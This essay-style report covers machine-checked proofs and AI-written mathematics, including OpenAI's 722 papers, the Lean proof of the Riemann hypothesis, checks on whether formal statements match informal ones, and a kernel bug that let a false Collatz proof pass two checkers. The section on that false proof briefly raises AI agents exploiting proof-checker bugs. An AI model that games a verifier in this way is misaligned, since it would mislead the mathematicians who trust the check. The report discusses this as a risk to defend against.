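Correcting for length in this way assumes that the extra text has no value. That is reasonable for a repeated list, but one proof may be longer than another because it includes and justifies a step that the other leaves out, and the correction would penalize it for doing so.

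## Case reports: proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians were arguing about proofs too long to read long before language models wrote any. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a finite list of configurations, too many to check by hand, and had a computer check them. People could read the argument for why the list was enough, but they had to trust the program that checked it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the long debate that followed over whether an argument no human can survey counts as a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, describes how Georges Gonthier answered this worry in 2005 with a version that Coq, a general-purpose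 proof assistant, could check. After that, nobody had to trust code written for this one theorem.

The Kepler conjecture is that equal spheres can fill at most about 74% of space, the share they fill when stacked like oranges on a market stall. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reported that they were "99% certain" but couldn't check all the computations. Hales had meanwhile started a project to write the whole proof in a formal language. The project finished in 2014, and Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

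The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, much as the primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. About a hundred authors wrote the proof in hundreds of articles, and no referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case remained unproved until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved it in more than 1,200 pages. For those 21 years, mathematicians' confidence in the theorem rested on an incomplete proof. The theorem turned out to be true, which Schechter says is usual even when the written proof has a flaw.

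### Belief as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as they read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it, not because it has a formal derivation. A formal proof that a program works is so long and dull that nobody does any of this, so they concluded that people can't come to believe it in the same way. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that they were claiming mathematics is trustworthy because people read it, not that mechanical checking fails.

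The social process has a mixed record. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. But that result was exceptionally important, and leading experts were reading the proof. Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong years after it was published. He thought the mistake had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees said much the same about refereeing. Voevodsky spent his last years working on machine-checked mathematics.

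A proof can also remain in dispute after publication. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, passed refereeing and appeared in his own institute's journal in 2021. In 2018, two other mathematicians had reported a gap that they thought small changes could not fix, and most of the field has not accepted the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

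Until recently, there were only as many proofs as people could write. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers written by its models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The models spent an average of about three hours on each result, less than the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees said it takes to check a paper.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, examines what OpenAI's release did and didn't establish. He counts 290 papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formal versions were finished.

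OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. About 60% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about a fifth of the time. The number of retractions also depends on how many papers somebody has read closely.

### Seventeen million lines, 203 files deep

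The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with the model Claude, of the hypothesis and its generalisation to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper, explaining that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

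*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the archive, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 24 working years. The chains of dependence between files are short relative to the size of the archive. A Lean file can use results from another file only if it imports that file, directly or through others, and the longest chain of imports has 203 files. If the files were spread evenly over 203 levels, each level would have more than 860 files that don't depend on one another.

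The depth in inferences is greater than 203, because each file contains many steps. A path through 203 files of average length would cover about 20,000 lines, or 0.1% of the archive. This estimate is rough because one line of Lean can stand for many small inferences, and a file may import another without essentially using it. Still, the pattern of dependence is clearly different from that of the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, in which every position depended on the one before.

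This shape lets checkers work on many files at once. Suppose each file takes one second to check and has to wait for the files it imports. One processor would need about 49 hours to check the whole archive, but unlimited processors would need under four minutes.

Length is also a poor measure of how much mathematics a proof contains. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a rewrite that proves the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer. The imaginary reader would finish it in about eight weeks. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody can calculate it yet for the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no complete human proof to compare with. The rewrite shows how much the factor would depend on who wrote the formal version.

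The argument can be summarised briefly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into 14 components. Deep results in number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. An analytic argument shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this bound, and a symmetry of the zeta function then places all the nontrivial zeros on the line. Most of the difficulty is in the bound, and a reader can follow this outline without being able to judge whether the bound holds.

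### Buzzard's four questions

In a post eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four.

**Does the Lean statement match the informal one?** Alpöge's main theorem uses the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had vetted years before. They had to consider details such as the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the library's construction assigns a value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that if this value had been zero, an early version of the statement would have been false merely because 1 would have counted as a zero off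 the line. The value is about −0.98, and the current definition excludes the point anyway. The statements about L-functions are Alpöge's own, so they needed a fresh reading.

**Does the code compile?** This can be hard to check simply because of the code's size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims until he had borrowed a machine with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann archive. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile without errors.

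**Does it prove that statement?** In a large archive, a familiar name can refer to an unfamiliar definition. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement in this file is the same as the theorem Alpöge's code proves.

**Is the proof valid?** Authors write Lean code that is closer to a set of instructions than to a proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns this code into a single program called a proof term, which the kernel checks. Volunteers exported the proof terms as inert data, so that no hidden code in the archive could interfere, and gave them to several checkers written in different programming languages. All the checkers accepted them, and one, nanoda, took under 28 minutes. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,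 repeated the main checks and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Nanoda checked 1,484,729 separate definitions and results. If a person had written them, and each had the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance could be no more than one in 14 million for there to be a 90% chance that all were right. No study of human reasoning has found an error rate nearly that low.

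### What a checker leaves to people

Buzzard gives an example of a faulty statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse, because the proof would compile with no sign of the error.

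How much people have to read depends on how many of the definitions are already in Mathlib.

| Statement | Lines to read, beyond Mathlib | Proof in Lean? |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation | about 20 | yes |
| OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture | 223 | yes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | yes |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | no |

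The length of the proof hardly matters here. The Riemann archive has the longest proof and the shortest statement. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes so many lines because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the geometric notions it uses. For the classification, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, the 5,600 lines define objects such as the sporadic groups, the 26 building blocks that fit no general pattern. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

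He thinks the theorem's proof is the best evidence that these definitions are right. If one of them described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, and the classification would be false. This argument works against definitions that leave something out, but it is less reassuring about a definition that is accidentally too broad, because that could make the theorem easier to prove.

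Careful people make mistakes of this kind too. Kallel and El Louadi describe one in the formal Kepler proof. It shows that within a ball of radius r, the density of a packing is at most

π/√18 + c/r

but it allows the constant c to differ between packings, whereas the intended statement has one constant for all of them. The kernel accepts either version. (The weaker one still implies the usual conjecture, because c/r shrinks to zero for any given packing as the ball grows.) Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files had proved.

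Kallel and El Louadi also measured ten results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August 2026. Lean checks the proofs, which are 379 times as long as the statements, so people have very little to read. But the statements introduce 218 new definitions instead of using Mathlib's, and somebody has to compare each one with its usual meaning. OpenAI recorded the release as reviewed by agents. A critic soon claimed that the groups in the Connes counterexample lack a required property, and after four weeks the dispute was still unresolved.

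They argue that no program can ever settle such questions. To compare a formal statement with an informal idea, a program would need a formal version of the idea, and somebody would have to check that version. The argument seems right, but their example is weaker than they suggest. By their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already verified the property the critic disputes, and only the other definitions are left to check.

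People can also test a statement from several directions, as with the fibres of Peirce's cable. Andrew Sutherland linked the Riemann result to statements that don't mention zeros at all. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, uses the sum H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For every whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most

H + e^H × ln H

The divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. Anyone can try other numbers. A mistake in Lean's definition of the zeta function would probably have broken the link between the two statements.

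A proof can reach a correct final statement through intermediate results that don't mean what readers expect. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare parts of Anthropic's Fermat proof with the papers it follows. Some intermediate results covered only the special case that the proof needed, and others used different definitions from the papers. None of these differences was an error, but it would be a mistake to cite the Lean proof as a check of those papers.

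### A false proof that two checkers accepted

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both the Lean kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Lean users can define a type of object by listing the ways to build it, and one type can be nested inside another, as when a tree is a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by generating an extra, hidden type. If a parameter of the definition played no part in building the objects, it disappeared from the hidden type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a malformed expression there and get the kernel to accept a contradiction,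 from which anything follows. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, so the exploit had to send the definition to the kernel directly. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

Nanoda did check that spot, but it had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar's proof passed only the older version of Nanoda. A proof had to exploit two unrelated mistakes to pass both checkers, which is a good reason to use more than one.

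A second checker gives less protection against an author who is looking for bugs, because the author can build a proof around one bug in each checker, as in the Collatz proof. AI models make these bugs much easier to find. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that they got very good at finding bugs in 2026, but that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one in Lean without being explicitly asked to. Checkers that share code also share mistakes, and a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its treatment of these types was copied from the kernel.

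Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are worth the effort. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and he would rather have a smaller kernel that assumes less. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. This shows that a second checker can catch errors the main kernel misses, but the search was deliberately looking for bugs, so Paulson may still be right that no extra checker has ever exposed an error in a proof that someone believed.

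Lean's developers also set out to prove that a checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision, and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. A second checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, in case the software that runs con-leche has a bug. Both accepted the Riemann proof. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. These assumptions are base claims that further checking cannot remove.

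### Hales against De Millo and Lipton

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, which science depends on. On this view, formal proof gives the assurance that referees could not give for his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, and AI has removed most of the labour. Formalising the Kepler proof took 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's model wrote the Fermat proof in 11 days.

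Formalising an argument can also show its author exactly where it fails. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a 60-page proof that no 3-by-3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the mistake but suggested writing the proof in Lean. Most of it went through, but one step failed because the paper had shown that an expression isn't the square of a polynomial and then treated its values as if they were never squares. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The reviewer had correctly guessed that there was an error, and writing the proof in Lean required Fukui to state the missing claim.

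In *The Industrialization of Noise* (November 2026), De Millo and Lipton return to their 1979 argument. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" of mathematics and make three objections to machine-checked proofs.

De Millo and Lipton first object to trusting the definitions. Euler thought that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cubical hole inside has twice as many of each and gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula applied to. This is a good example of why people need to read the statements of theorems. The Riemann proof, however, is a clear counterexample to De Millo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

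Then they ask who checks the checker. They present the Collatz episode as a case of checkers sharing blind spots, although the two bugs that mattered were unrelated. They also warn that a single false lemma in a shared library could undermine every proof that depends on it. That danger is real, but people can recheck a library whenever somebody improves a checker. Nanoda took half an hour on the Riemann proof, which suggests that rechecking is practical. The regress of checkers has no end, but like Hume's regress of self-doubt, it needn't destroy confidence.

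Their last objection is that even a perfect proof is useless if nobody can read it. In their view, a machine-checked proof conveys only whether the result has been verified, and mathematics advances when people take the ideas in one proof and use them elsewhere. They seem right about how ideas spread, but "useless" seems too strong. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee is now unconditional, and people can use the test without understanding why.

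### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians who accept the new results share the last complaint. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know a result until he has studied it and failed to doubt it. Stepan Nesterov compares proofs with software in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), on the same site. He notes that people happily use a neural network that plays chess even though nobody can say what it has understood about the game.

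Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that formalising a theorem is a way of understanding it. That is plausible for somebody who spends months writing a proof in Lean and has to decide how to define everything, but it is less reassuring when a model writes the code and nobody reads it.

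Fukui calls what is left over an "understanding debt". Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. The theorem is certain, but its explanation is still a draft, and other mathematicians have proposed a large collaboration to write a version that people can read.

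People have been able to understand other AI proofs. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that when answering yes-or-no questions about a body of data, a quantum computer can't, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In early November 2026, an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reported that human experts had read and understood it. Earlier, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. On the day the result was announced, five mathematicians published a version of the proof that they had digested and checked.

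In both of these cases, people could check the whole argument and learn its ideas. For the Riemann hypothesis, a model produced most of the proof, programs checked it, and people have only begun to understand it.

### Why mathematics may be the most favourable case

Few other fields could have settled a question like this in a day. In mathematics, the rules of inference are exact, so a short program can apply them to a million steps as reliably as to one. The base claims are a few axioms that everybody can list. Models checking proofs in ordinary language accepted unsupported premises because the premises sounded like common knowledge, but a proof assistant would reject them.

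The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case for checking, even by the standards of mathematics. Because it was famous, nobody had to be persuaded that it mattered, and dozens of people volunteered their computers. Experts had written the formal statement before anyone had a proof to defend. Fukui points out that most theorems have no formal statement written in advance, and that readers should be more suspicious when authors choose their own.

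Outside mathematics, a chain usually depends on facts about the world. In the hospital example, a proof assistant could confirm every multiplication, but it couldn't check whether the trial treated 40% of its patients, or whether "responded" meant the same thing to every doctor. Many steps are also only probable, like the inference that Sarah is going for a run, and there is no kernel for deciding how probable they are. Software can rerun the calculations in a medical study if the researchers publish their data. But people still have to judge whether the study measured the right thing, or leave that to language models, which still miss errors.
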